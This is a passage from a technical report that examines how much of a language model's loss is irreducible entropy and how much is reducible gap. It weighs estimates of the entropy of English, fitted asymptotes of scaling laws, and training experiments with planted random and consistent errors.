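Finzi and colleagues consider all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit. They choose the program with the lowest sum of its length and its average loss on the data, both measured in bits. The loss of this program is the time-bounded entropy, and its length is the epiplexity, which measures how much structure a predictor with the same time limit can find. The output of a pseudorandom generator has almost the highest possible time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, while a repeating pattern has little of either.

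They also trained language models on cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change step by step. A fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The models saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The first row determines the last, so the floor is zero under every rule. With rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict well. With rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as computing power increased, and with rule 30 the models made no progress. Someone who saw only the flat loss curve for rule 30 might conclude that the models had reached the floor.

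In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues hid some cells of the first row and asked a model to predict the row four steps later under rule 30. With h hidden cells, the loss settled at h bits, the amount of missing information. But the computing power needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h. So missing information may set a floor on a model's loss, and the loss may still be far above that floor because the model lacks computing power.

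The identity from the start of the report, loss = H(p) + KL(p||q), puts nearly all of the loss on pseudorandom text into the reducible gap. That loss is reducible only in principle, because no model with a feasible amount of compute could reduce it. How much this matters depends on the corpus. Finzi and colleagues mention configuration files full of access keys and hashes, but ordinary prose presumably contains little text that is deterministic but infeasible to compute.

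Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures structure whether or not that structure is relevant to a task, so it does not identify what is worth learning. A myth that every author repeats counts as structure because a program can use it to predict the text.

### What counts as a different outcome

The loss treats different strings of tokens as different outcomes, even if they mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates the consequence with a model's answers to the question "What is the capital of France?"

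| Answer | Probability | Probability of the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| It's Paris | 0.4 | (same meaning) |
| London | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Entropy in nats | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The entropy of the strings equals the entropy of the meanings plus the average entropy of the wording given the meaning. The wording accounts for 0.62 nats here, about two thirds of the total. Program code is a more extreme case because many different programs pass the same tests. Majumdar notes that the tokens can therefore have an entropy above zero while the ceiling R* for what the program does is 1.

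Kuhn and colleagues compute the entropy of meanings, which they call semantic entropy, by sampling several answers and grouping those that imply each other in the context of the question. A separate language model classifies whether one answer implies another. In a manual check of 300 answers, its classifications were correct for 92.7% of answers on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, found, however, that such judges can give two correct answers a low similarity score when one is much wordier than the other. Pairs like "It is Paris." and a full sentence that also names France had an average similarity of only 0.29. General-purpose software for comparing sentences made the opposite mistake, giving an average of 0.91 to pairs in which one answer had the key fact changed. The same set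 of answers can therefore have a high or a low semantic entropy, depending on the judge. Hoche and colleagues trained a judge specifically to compare the fact in question, and it improved the detection of wrong answers in 120 of 126 settings.

Even a perfect judge of meaning would not detect a mismatch. Hoche and colleagues point out that their method groups answers that agree, whether or not they are correct. If a model always answers, in varying words, that a bull charges because of the cape's colour, its semantic entropy is zero even though the answer is false. These methods also measure the entropy of the model's answers, which equals the entropy of the corpus only if the model has matched the corpus.

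### Variation that designers want and variation they do not

Grouping answers by meaning does not separate wanted from unwanted variation either. In the example from Kuhn and colleagues, the remaining 0.33 nats come from a wrong answer, but if the question were "Which European capital should I visit in May?", a designer might want the same 0.33 nats. Similarly, disagreement among writers on a scientific question leaves a predictor with uncertainty about what the next author will write, whether the question is open or settled. Designers might want a model to reproduce the spread of opinion on an open question, but they would not on a settled one.

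*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard view that aleatoric uncertainty arises when a prompt has several equally valid responses, as in storytelling. This definition makes randomness depend on which responses the designers approve of. "Sydney" is not a valid answer when the, question is the capital of Australia, but if 30% of authors think it is, a predictor cannot know whether it is reading one of them. Ou and colleagues find the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty too crude and replace it with four sources of variation: the input, the model's parameters, the token probabilities and the procedure for choosing among tokens. These categories help to locate where variation arises in a model, but not to decide whether anyone wants that variation.

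The two questions can be closely connected, as spelling shows. Suppose authors write "recieve" for "receive" 5% of the time, but an author who has already done so once in a text does it again 99% of the time. The model's designers always want the correct spelling.

| Preceding text | Probability of "recieve" | Entropy | Target mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| has not used the word | 0.05 | 0.199 | 0.051 |
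| contains "recieve" once | 0.99 | 0.056 | 4.605 |

In the top row, the misspelling is a random error, one whose form a predictor cannot infer from the context. It raises the floor and is also a mismatch, so randomness and mismatch overlap. In the bottom row, it is a consistent error, one that follows a rule and that a good predictor learns to reproduce. The extra context makes the text easier to predict and the mismatch about ninety times as large. A user who misspells the word in a prompt puts the model in the bottom row's situation.

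### Can one define the two kinds of uncertainty at all?

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the usual definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. Suppose you know that a coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which. Your epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum for researchers who measure it by how much the remaining hypotheses disagree, but close to zero for those who measure it by how many hypotheses remain, because only two are left.

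The term "aleatoric uncertainty" is ambiguous in a similar way. If you fit a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error remains however much data you collect. Some people define aleatoric uncertainty as the error that remains with the best model of the chosen kind, which includes this error. Others define it as the variation in the data at each point, and so exclude error that a curved model would remove. The fitted asymptote of a scaling law has the same ambiguity.

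Estimating the two uncertainties does not settle which variation is random either. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments with many different methods in which the estimates of the two uncertainties had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so in practice they measured almost the same thing.

Their last argument is about chatbots. The question "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" has different answers in different countries. The chatbot's uncertainty is irreducible, and so aleatoric, if it has to answer at once, but reducible, and so epistemic, if it can ask which country the user means. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* criticises an earlier method for labelling such uncertainty aleatoric while proposing to reduce it by asking the user. The paper proposes calling uncertainty epistemic if the available experiments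 can reduce it, and calling the rest "effectively" aleatoric relative to a stated list of sources.

Much of this has a good reply, part of which Kirchhof and colleagues mention themselves. At a fixed point in a conversation, the text so far leaves a definite amount of uncertainty, and a follow-up question changes the text. The entropy of p after a given context does not depend on anybody's hypotheses or choice of model. Suppose each record in a corpus lists tosses of a single coin, which is two-headed in half the records and two-tailed in the other half. The entropy of the first toss in a record is ln 2 and that of every later toss is zero, whatever one calls the uncertainty. The floor does not involve a learner, so disputes about how to describe a learner's ignorance do not affect it.

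But the reply depends on a fixed corpus distribution, which a collection of text does not determine by itself. Most long passages occur only once, so to say how uncertain a continuation was, we have to imagine a wider population of texts that people might have written, and different populations give different entropies. This seems tolerable for an idealisation, as long as we don't expect to know the floor to three decimal places. Kirchhof and colleagues also accept that the two terms remain useful, particularly for discussing training, if authors define them.

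The distinction between randomness and target mismatch still holds because it does not depend on the disputed division. Randomness is a property of p once the context and the unit are fixed. Mismatch compares p with g, and the comparison involves neither a learner nor its computing power. However, a model's remaining loss does not consist of a random share and a mismatched share, since in the bull example the mismatch is far larger than the whole loss.

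The choice of unit also affects the mismatch. Suppose the designers write down "Paris" as the intended answer, and the corpus has the three answers from the table with the same probabilities. The mismatch is −ln 0.5, or 0.69 nats, if we compare strings, and −ln 0.9, or 0.11 nats, if we compare meanings. Most of the string-level mismatch therefore comes from wording that the designers probably did not care about. Grouping outcomes can never increase a KL divergence, but groups that are too broad can hide a real fault. If Paris and London both count as "a city", the mismatch is zero.

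## Estimates of the floor

The floor is a single number once the corpus and the amount of context are fixed. Researchers were trying to measure it for English long before large language models existed. Estimates are given in bits per character, nats per token or nats per byte. One nat is 1.44 bits, and plain English takes about one byte per character, so bits per character and bits per byte are nearly the same. Converting a per-token figure to bits per byte also requires the average token length. At 4 bytes per token, a loss of 2.6 nats per token is 0.94 bits per byte.

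### Guessing the next letter

Claude Shannon published the first estimate in 1951, based on having people read a passage and guess the next character. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) puts his result at about 1 bit per character. Each character would carry 4.8 bits if the 26 letters and the space were equally likely, so printed English is about 80% redundant.

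Suppose a reader guesses each character of a text until the guess is right, and we write down the number of guesses instead of the character. Anyone who could reproduce the reader's guesses could recover the text from these numbers, so the text cannot have more entropy than the numbers do. In an invented example, the reader needs one guess 80% of the time, two guesses 10% of the time, and three or four guesses 5% of the time each, which gives the numbers an entropy of 1.02 bits per character. A better guesser would need only one guess more often and so give a lower figure. Shannon also calculated a lower bound from this kind of data, but it can exceed the true entropy if the reader does not rank the characters as a perfect predictor would.

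The estimate also depends on how much preceding text the reader has seen. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2026) reports that Shannon thought the entropy stopped falling after about 100 characters of context. Wolfgang Hilberg later argued that the same data fit a decline in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of preceding characters. If the entropy were 1 bit after 100 characters and Hilberg's rule held, it would be 0.1 bits after 10,000 and would approach zero in very long texts.

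Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, writes the total entropy of a passage of m characters as

H(m) = h·m + G(m),

where G grows more slowly than m. Whether h is above zero for natural language is still an open question, she notes, and estimates of it converge extremely slowly. The floor of a particular model's task could be well above zero even if h were zero, because the model sees only a limited context and has to predict the early parts of every document with hardly any.

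### The loss of a large model as an upper bound

Because the reducible gap is never negative, a model's loss on fresh text is an upper bound on the floor. Software can use a model's probabilities to compress a text to about as many bits as the model's total loss on it, so losses can be compared with compressed file sizes. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) cites 2.58 bits per byte for the compression program gzip on text from Wikipedia, and 0.85 for a transformer trained on modest hardware. On excerpts from a text corpus called the Pile, it cites 0.55 for DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and 0.54 for Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion. The Pile has been public since 2020, so both models may have trained on parts of it, in which case their losses are not valid bounds.

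Zhong and colleagues summed the loss of Llama-3.3-70B over each of 925 Reddit stories, which were between about 100 and 2,500 tokens long. The total rose with length at 2.56 nats per token. They assume 3 to 4 characters per token, which gives 0.92 to 1.23 bits per character, and conclude that this agrees with Shannon's estimate. But with the 4.79 characters per token that Scheibner and colleagues report for another model on web pages, the estimate would be 0.77 bits per character.

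Zhong and colleagues also estimate the number without using a model's loss. They describe a story as a tree in which the whole text splits into at most K chunks, and each chunk splits again until only single tokens remain. If all possible splits are equally likely, the entropy of such trees grows in proportion to the length of the text. For K = 4, the value that best matches how a language model divides the Reddit stories, the entropy is about 2.5 nats per token. This is very close to 2.56, but the calculation uses only the sizes of the chunks, not the words in them. The estimate also rises with K, and Zhong and colleagues suggest only that this structure may account for much of the entropy of language.

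Scheibner and colleagues measured how the loss depends on context length. They ran four models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters on tens of thousands of web pages and recorded the average loss at each distance from the start of the page. The loss was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters, much more slowly than Hilberg's rule would suggest. Poems had a higher loss than web pages and seemed to reach a plateau. An estimate of the floor therefore means little unless it specifies the context length and the type of text.

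Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the four models had almost exactly the same loss. They could all have reached the floor, but models with similar designs and training text could also share the same shortcomings. The entropy of a model's probabilities measures the model's uncertainty and doesn't depend on which token actually follows. For three of the four models, the average entropy was close to the loss. Scheibner and colleagues point out that this would happen if the models were nearly perfect, but that it has other possible explanations.

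One such explanation is calibration. A model is calibrated if, whenever it gives certain probabilities, the tokens that follow occur with those frequencies. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, prove that the loss of a calibrated model equals the average entropy of its predictions, however little it knows. Suppose that half of all contexts make "yes" certain and the other half make "no" certain, and that a model always gives each a probability of 0.5. It is perfectly calibrated. Its loss and its average entropy are both 0.69 nats, and the floor is zero. In general, the reducible gap of a calibrated model is

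I(Y; X | q),

the information about the next token Y that the context X contains and that the model's prediction q leaves out. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried to correct the calibration of 45 public models, the loss fell by less than 0.34%. As far as their corrections can detect, these models are well calibrated, so the entropy of their predictions adds little to what their losses already show.

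Badger and Neligeorge try to get a lower bound on file size by letting a second network read the whole text, including the part still to be predicted, and pass a short summary to the predictor. The summary's bits count toward the file size. In one early version, the predictor's loss was only 0.3 nats per token, but the summary added another 5.54. An ordinary model with the same computing power had a total loss of 2.6. Later versions combine a much smaller summary with an ordinary next-token predictor and learn more efficiently than ordinary models.

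Badger and Neligeorge use models of this kind to estimate the entropy of individual tokens. The total code length of a text is still an upper bound, because the summary and the corrections together reproduce the text exactly. The estimate for a single token is harder to interpret, because the summary comes partly from the tokens it helps to predict. Badger and Neligeorge report that ordinary models generalise better if training brings the loss on each token down to its estimated entropy and no further. This suggests that the estimates capture some real difference between predictable and unpredictable tokens, but training could benefit from them even if the values were inaccurate.

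### Extending the curve

The constant in a scaling law, its fitted asymptote, is an estimate of the floor itself rather than an upper bound on it. Henighan and colleagues fitted such constants for several kinds of data, once by varying model size and once by varying computing power. All values are in nats per token.

| Data | Constant from model size | Constant from computing power |
|---|---|---|
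| Images of 8 by 8 pixels | 3.12 | 3.13 |
| Video | 1.01 | 0.95 |
| Computer-generated maths problems | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Language | none | none |

The entropy of a dataset cannot depend on which of the two a researcher varies, so at least one of the figures for mathematics is badly wrong. Henighan and colleagues suspect the discrepancy comes from weight decay, a training setting that tends to hurt performance early in training and help later.

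The estimate of the floor is most convincing for the tiny images, which have 192 tokens each, one for each colour value of each pixel. By the fitted formula, the loss of a model with a billion parameters is only 0.02 nats per token above the constant, or about 4 nats per image out of roughly 600. The curve has almost flattened within the range of the experiment, so the estimate needs little extrapolation. For language, Henighan and colleagues used a formula with no constant, so the predicted loss falls towards zero as models grow. They wrote that even the largest models did not yet allow a meaningful estimate of the entropy.

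Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues did fit a constant for language. Arora and Goyal quote their law as

L(N, D) = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

in nats per token. At 4 bytes per token, 1.61 is 0.58 bits per byte. For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the two fractions come to 0.08 and 0.16, so by this formula 87% of its loss is floor. The formula of Henighan and colleagues, however, predicts a loss of 1.60 for a model with 175 billion parameters, which is already slightly below that floor. The two teams used different text and different tokens, so this is not a contradiction, but it shows how little a constant means away from its own experiment. Arora and Goyal warn that the constants hold only for one architecture and one way of training. The asymptote changes with the quality of the training data as well.

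Even within one experiment, small errors in the losses become large errors in the asymptote. Suppose that we train three models, each ten times as large as the one before, on unlimited data, and that their losses are L₁, L₂ and L₃. If the loss follows E + A/N^α, each step multiplies the distance above E by the same factor. Therefore (L₂ − E)² = (L₁ − E)(L₃ − E), and solving for E gives

E = (L₁L₃ − L₂²) / (L₁ + L₃ − 2L₂).

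With losses of 2.60, 2.30 and 2.10, the estimated asymptote E is 1.70. If the third loss were 2.11, E would be 1.78, and if it were 2.09, E would be 1.60. An error of 0.01 in the third loss changes E by about ten times as much.

The choice of formula matters more. The same three losses also fit E + A/(c + k) exactly with E = 1.10, A = 6 and c = 4, where k is the number of tenfold increases in size.

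| Model size | Power law, E = 1.70 | Alternative, E = 1.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| 1,000 | 1.97 | 1.96 |
| 10,000 | 1.88 | 1.85 |

The two formulas' floors differ by 0.60 nats, but a developer who trained a fourth model ten times as large as the third would have to measure its loss to within 0.01 nats to tell the formulas apart. Researchers prefer power laws because they have fitted well over a wide range of sizes. That is a good reason to use them to predict the next model's loss, but a much weaker reason to trust their estimates for an infinitely large model.

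Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used recent models to show how wide the range of estimates is. They collected English web pages in August 2026, to make it less likely that any model had seen them in training, and fitted loss curves to 28 groups of models from five families. Each family had its own formula for how loss falls with size, but all shared one floor. The best-fitting floor was 0.317 nats per byte. They then fixed the floor at other values, refitted everything else, and kept every floor whose squared error was at most about 26% above the minimum. This gave a range of 0.260 to 0.352, but they lowered the top to 0.334 because a model had already reached that loss on the text.

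The range is 0.375 to 0.481 bits per byte. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues treat it as a measure of sensitivity, not a full margin of error, because it leaves out systematic mistakes, among other things. They also compare two formulas for the size-dependent part of the law, which fit about equally well and would diverge only for larger models.

Developers usually want to know the gap, which is subject to all of this uncertainty. One family includes three models with 9.7 billion parameters that differ only in the random numbers used in training. Their average loss on the web pages is 0.446 nats per byte.

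| Assumed floor | Reducible gap | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.260 | 0.186 | 42% |
| 0.317 | 0.129 | 29% |
| 0.334 | 0.113 | 25% |

For another part of the study, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small models that read text byte by byte, with at most 512 bytes of context, on web pages selected for educational value. They extrapolated the losses of public models under the same conditions to get a working floor of 0.593 bits per byte. The best model they tested, Kimi-K2-Base from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a loss of 0.638, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had 0.682. If 0.593 is right, only 7% of Kimi's loss is reducible. They also repeated their analysis with the floor at 0.638, which would mean none of Kimi's loss is reducible.

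Here are the main figures for English text in one unit.

| Estimate | Text and context | Bits per byte | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon, 1951 | printed English | about 1 | from human guesses |
| Zhong and colleagues | Reddit stories | 0.92 to 1.23 | upper bound |
| Llama 3.1, cited by Badger and Neligeorge | excerpts from the Pile | 0.54 | upper bound, if the text was new to the model |
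| Hoffmann and colleagues | Chinchilla's training text | about 0.58 | fitted asymptote |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | educational web pages, 512 bytes | 0.593 | fitted asymptote |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | recent web pages, about 1,000 tokens | 0.458 | fitted asymptote |

Most of these values lie between about 0.45 and 1, but they are not increasingly accurate measurements of one quantity. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues made two estimates that differ by 0.135, using different text and context for each.

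### One continuation for each context

All these methods work around the fact that a corpus records only one continuation of each long context. A distribution that gives the recorded word a probability of one in every context fits the corpus perfectly and has zero entropy. Ruling it out requires an assumption about how similar contexts behave, such as a scaling law.

Natural repetition helps estimate the floor only for short contexts. Tanaka-Ishii counted repeated passages in a novel of 586,533 characters and found none longer than about 60 characters.

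A second continuation of the same context would make a real difference. If two writers independently continue the same text, the probability that they choose the same next token is c = Σ p(x)². The entropy is the average of −ln p(x), and −ln c is minus the logarithm of the average of p(x). Because the logarithm is a concave function, the second can never be larger than the first, so

H(p) ≥ −ln c.

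This is a lower bound on the floor, which can't be obtained from any model's loss. It separates the two cases that had the same loss at the start. Two readers always agree on who feared violence in Winograd's sentence about the councilmen, so c is 1 and the bound is zero. Two tosses of a fair coin agree half the time, so the bound is 0.69 nats, which is the coin's exact entropy. For the coin that lands heads 80% of the time, c is 0.68 and the bound is 0.39 nats, somewhat below the true entropy of 0.50 nats.

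The bound also holds for a whole corpus, with c as the average agreement rate across contexts. If pairs of writers agreed on the next token 40% of the time, the floor would be at least 0.92 nats per token. With many continuations of each context instead of two, one could estimate the entropy itself.

Measuring how often volunteers agree when they continue a text fits well with Arora and Goyal's view that separating entropy from the gap requires people. But the volunteers are not a sample of the people who would have written the text. Most of them would continue an article on plasma physics very differently from a physicist, so their agreement rate would measure variation among volunteers, not among physicists. The method is most convincing where the volunteers resemble the original writers, as with everyday stories or chat.

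An easier substitute is to compare several models on the same context. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues average the logarithms of the models' probabilities and rescale the resulting probabilities to sum to one. This pooled prediction has a lower loss than the models do on average. Since its loss cannot be below the floor, the difference must be part of the models' average gap above the floor. For the three models with 9.7 billion parameters, pooling lowers the loss from 0.446 to 0.435 nats per byte, so at least 0.011 nats per byte of the average loss is reducible.

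But disagreement between models reveals only a small part of the gap. Another model's loss of 0.334 on the same text shows that the gap is at least 0.112, about ten times what disagreement reveals. Models trained on the same data make many of the same mistakes, and pooling cannot remove the mistakes they all share. For the same reason, the close agreement that Scheibner and colleagues found between three models is weak evidence that those models were near the floor. The share of the gap that disagreement reveals seems to grow with model size. In this family, with a floor of 0.334 and a correction for the small number of models, it rises from 9% at 447 million parameters to 14% at 9.7 billion.

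### Images with a known floor

Khorasani and colleagues avoid the problem with their artificial world of images, whose probabilities they know. They start from photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals, a dataset called AFHQ, and train a separate normalising flow on each class. A normalising flow is a network that converts an image into random-looking numbers and can also run backwards. It can therefore generate new images and give the exact probability density of any image. For an image x and a class y, Bayes' rule then gives

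p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / Σ p(x|y′) p(y′),

where the sum runs over all classes. These are the true probabilities of the classes in the artificial world, so the floor follows by averaging their entropy. It is 0.012 nats for AFHQ. For a second world, built from small images in the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset, it is 0.10 nats. Even a perfect classifier would make mistakes on 0.23% of the AFHQ images and 4.03% of the ImageNet ones.

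Khorasani and colleagues then trained ordinary classifiers on images from these worlds and measured the reducible gap directly. The table gives their AFHQ results for ResNet-18, a widely used image network, and for a Vision Transformer, which adapts the design of language models to images. Gaps are in nats, and the shares are calculated from the floor of 0.012.

| Training images | ResNet-18 gap | Share of its loss | Vision Transformer gap | Share of its loss |
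|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.160 | 93% | 0.131 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 0.090 | 88% | 0.141 | 92% |
| 5,000 | 0.058 | 83% | 0.099 | 89% |
| 10,000 | 0.033 | 73% | 0.117 | 91% |
| 40,000 | 0.026 | 68% | 0.117 | 91% |

Their main claim is that the floor hides continued learning because it makes up most of the loss at large sample sizes, so the loss looks flat while the gap keeps shrinking. The AFHQ figures do not support this. Even at 40,000 images, ResNet-18's gap is more than twice the floor. Between 10,000 and 40,000 images, the gap falls by 21% and the loss by 16%, so the progress would have been visible in the loss.

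The claim is more plausible where the floor is large. If the floor is 2 nats and the gap halves from 0.02 to 0.01, the loss changes by only 0.5%. Henighan and colleagues found something similar when they took models that generate images and trained them further to classify images. Larger models continued to do better, even at sizes where the loss on generating images had almost levelled off.

The Vision Transformer better illustrates how a flat loss curve can mislead. Its loss hardly changes between 10,000 and 40,000 images, but about nine tenths of that loss is the gap above the floor. Someone who extended the loss curve without knowing this would put the floor near 0.13 nats, ten times its true value. Khorasani and colleagues write that the two networks reach similar total losses with many images. That is hard to reconcile with their own decomposition, because adding the same floor to the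 two gaps gives total losses of 0.038 and 0.129.

On ImageNet, the gap stopped shrinking between about 2,000 and 10,000 images, then began to shrink again. A developer who saw the loss level off there might have stopped adding data too early.

Extrapolation would not have found the floor for ResNet-18. Its total losses at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 images are 0.172, 0.102 and 0.045, and the formula for three equally spaced sizes gives an asymptote of −0.20 nats, which is impossible for an entropy. The formula fails because the first tenfold increase in data cuts the network's gap to the floor by 44% and the second by 63%, whereas a power law would cut it by the same proportion each time. With so few points, this network's scaling is at best a rough power law, although Khorasani and colleagues call it a clean one.

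The "exact" floor of 0.012 nats for AFHQ also depends on a setting that Khorasani and colleagues chose. They smoothed the class probabilities with a temperature of 500, which normally means dividing the log densities by 500 before applying Bayes' rule. If an image's log density is 1,000 nats higher as a cat than as a dog, the odds that it is a cat are e^1000 to one without smoothing and about 7 to one with it. They used no such smoothing for ImageNet.

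Knowing the true probabilities is useful in practice. Khorasani and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the ImageNet images a classifier trains on next. Choosing the images with the largest gap improved accuracy 1.6 times as much as choosing those on which the classifier was most uncertain. The second method wastes training on images that are ambiguous for everyone. Training on the full class probabilities, which is equivalent to having unlimited labels for each image, also gave better accuracy than training on single labels at four of five sample sizes, but by at most about one percentage point.

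Their experiment on changed training data is more relevant to target mismatch. They trained classifiers on altered AFHQ images and tested them all on the same unaltered images.

| Training data | Accuracy on similar images | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| equal classes, no noise | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| classes 70/20/10, no noise | 98.8% | 97.4% |
| equal classes, strong noise | 98.0% | 76.9% |

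Khorasani and colleagues' experiment does not support their conclusion that the type of shift matters far more than its size. The conclusion depends on comparing unequal classes and noise at a similar KL divergence, but their formula for the divergence counts only the class proportions. It gives 0.293 nats for the unequal classes and almost zero for the noise, however strong the noise is. Their finding that divergence hardly predicts the loss of accuracy fails for the same reason. The experiment does show that a large change in class proportions was nearly harmless here and that strong noise was harmful, although the damage from noise varied a great deal between runs.

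The middle column is at least as important. A developer who tested each classifier on images like its training images would have measured about 98% accuracy every time, with no sign that one classifier got almost a quarter of the unaltered images wrong.

### Why a perfect estimate would not reveal a mismatch

Even if someone solved all these problems and found the exact floor of a corpus, that floor would not determine the target mismatch. If every author swapped "colour" and "movement" in the bull example, the target mismatch would fall from 4.50 nats to zero, but the floor would still be 0.056 nats, because entropy does not depend on which word has which probability.

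The same exchange works in the artificial setting of Khorasani and colleagues, where the only uncertainty about the floor comes from the smoothing. Swapping the labels "cat" and "dog" on every image would leave the floor at 0.012 nats. A ResNet-18 trained on 40,000 of the relabeled images should again have a gap of about 0.026, even though it would label nearly every cat a dog.

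## Experiments with random and consistent errors in the training data

Nobody has a list of the mistakes in a web corpus, so it is hard to tell which of a model's mistakes come from the text. Some researchers therefore build a corpus and add the mistakes themselves, so that they know every right and wrong answer in it. They then train a model on the corpus and test which answers the model is more likely to give. They can also compare the effects of random and consistent errors by adding the same number of each to separate copies of the corpus.

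### Maths problems with a right and a wrong solution

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small transformers from scratch on 5,000 maths problems. Each problem appears twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. For "Expand and simplify 3 * (2x + 5) - 4x", the correct answer is 2x + 15. In one version of the corpus, each wrong solution contains a random error, which might give 2x + 11. In the other version, all wrong solutions to a given type of problem follow the same false rule, for example that a(b + c) equals ab + c, which gives 2x + 5.

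An obvious test is to compare the probabilities that a model gives to the correct solution and to one wrong solution. But this test favours the correct solution whenever mistakes can take many forms. If a slip can take twelve forms and the model knows only that half of all solutions are wrong, it gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one about 0.04. The correct solution then wins every comparison, although the model expects right and wrong solutions equally often. Krestnikov therefore lists every wrong solution that the corpus-writing program could have produced for a problem, and calculates the aggregate share:

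share = P(correct) / ( P(correct) + Σ P(wrong) ).

A model that matches the corpus frequencies has a share of exactly 50%, however many forms the mistakes can take. This is the null value, expected if the model has no preference. The table gives averages over four training runs, in percent. The last column includes only problems whose right and wrong solutions have the same length, because shorter strings tend to get higher probabilities and the rule-based mistakes are slightly shorter on average.

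| Parameters | Random errors: wins in pairs | Random errors: share | Consistent errors: share | Consistent errors, equal length: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7 | 18.6 | 43.5 | 46.7 |
| 12 million | 84.1 | 31.6 | 45.8 | 48.3 |
| 26 million | 89.2 | 44.1 | 46.4 | 48.1 |
| 86 million | 87.4 | 59.0 | 48.8 | 49.3 |

The largest model favors correct solutions over ones with random errors, though by much less than the comparison in pairs suggests, and does not favor them over solutions that follow a consistent false rule. Krestnikov got almost the same results at this size, 59.4% for random errors and 50.1% for the false rule, with a second corpus in which the correct and incorrect solutions are for different problems.

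Small models give a lot of probability to strings they have never seen, including wrong solutions on the list, so their low shares do not mean that they prefer mistakes. On a related corpus with no mistakes, the correct answer's share was 99.7% for the largest model and 64.1% for the smallest. The smaller models could therefore have a weak preference for correct solutions that does not show up in the share. On the second corpus, the preference shows up in models with 12 million parameters or more.

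### Why the preference would disappear at the floor

Half of the solutions are correct in both versions of the corpus. A model at the floor would therefore have a share of 50% in both, and the 59.0% can only come from an imperfect fit. The preference raises the loss by at least

0.5 ln(0.5/0.59) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.41) = 0.016 nats per solution.

This is very small for a solution dozens of characters long, so a model can have a noticeable preference for the truth while its loss is close to the minimum.

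One plausible reason an imperfect fit favours correct solutions is that a model can work them out from the problem, whereas it has to memorise random mistakes one by one. Krestnikov's experiments were meant to establish such a mechanism, in which models favour whatever takes less information to store, but they did not. The share leaves out any probability the model gives to strings that are neither correct nor on the list. A model that gave 0.50 to the correct solution, 0.35 to the listed mistakes and 0.15 to other strings would also have a share of 59%. It would give the correct solution no more probability than the corpus does, and would only be bad at imitating the mistakes.

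Krestnikov withdrew three claims from the first version of the paper: that the preference for truth grows with the amount of information needed to store the false system, that consistent errors do better than correct solutions, and that the preference for truth exists at every model size. The first claim relied on comparisons with a single wrong answer. When the corpus used two false rules at random instead of one, the correct solution won 79% of pairs, up from 47%, but its aggregate share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The second claim came from the difference in length.

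One corpus is an exception to the finding about consistent errors. Its false rule adds a fixed number to the first multiplication in a problem and does the rest correctly. The correct solution had a share of 62.6% at 3.5 million parameters and 55.6% at 86 million. Each problem has only one possible wrong answer and the lengths match, so neither of the usual objections applies, and Krestnikov has no explanation. The preference is weaker in the larger models, as expected if it came from an imperfect fit, but four model sizes are limited evidence.

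Krestnikov also tested errors between the two extremes. Each wrong answer was the right one plus one of ten offsets, and one or more digits in the problem determined which. The table shows the results for a model with 474 million parameters on new problems of equal length.

| How the corpus chooses its wrong answer | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| at random | 54.9% |
| by the sum of three digits | 48.8% |
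| by the sum of two digits | 49.2% |
| by one digit | 43.4% |
| one false rule for all problems of a type | 49.9% |

The model can learn the dependence on one digit fairly well, and the correct answer's share of the probability then falls below 50%. The correct answer is still about twice as probable as the wrong answer that the digit selects, so the low share does not mean that the model prefers a learnable falsehood. Of the probability on the listed answers, the correct answer gets about 43%, the selected wrong answer 24%, and all the other wrong answers together 32%. A model at the floor would give 50% to each of the first two. Krestnikov notes that a model less sure of its arithmetic would also produce a low share, and the saved results are not enough to tell the two explanations apart. The contrast with random errors persisted in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters.

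Even when most training solutions contain random errors, a model can favor correct solutions more than their share of the corpus would predict. With four random errors for every correct solution, matching the corpus would give correct solutions a share of 20%, but the model with 86 million parameters gave them 36.1%. When the errors followed a consistent rule, the smallest model preferred the more common kind of solution. It preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training solutions were false, and in 90% when 80% were.

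All these results come from a preprint by a single author. The code and the results of individual runs are public, but some conditions had only two training runs.

### Low temperature as a remedy for random errors

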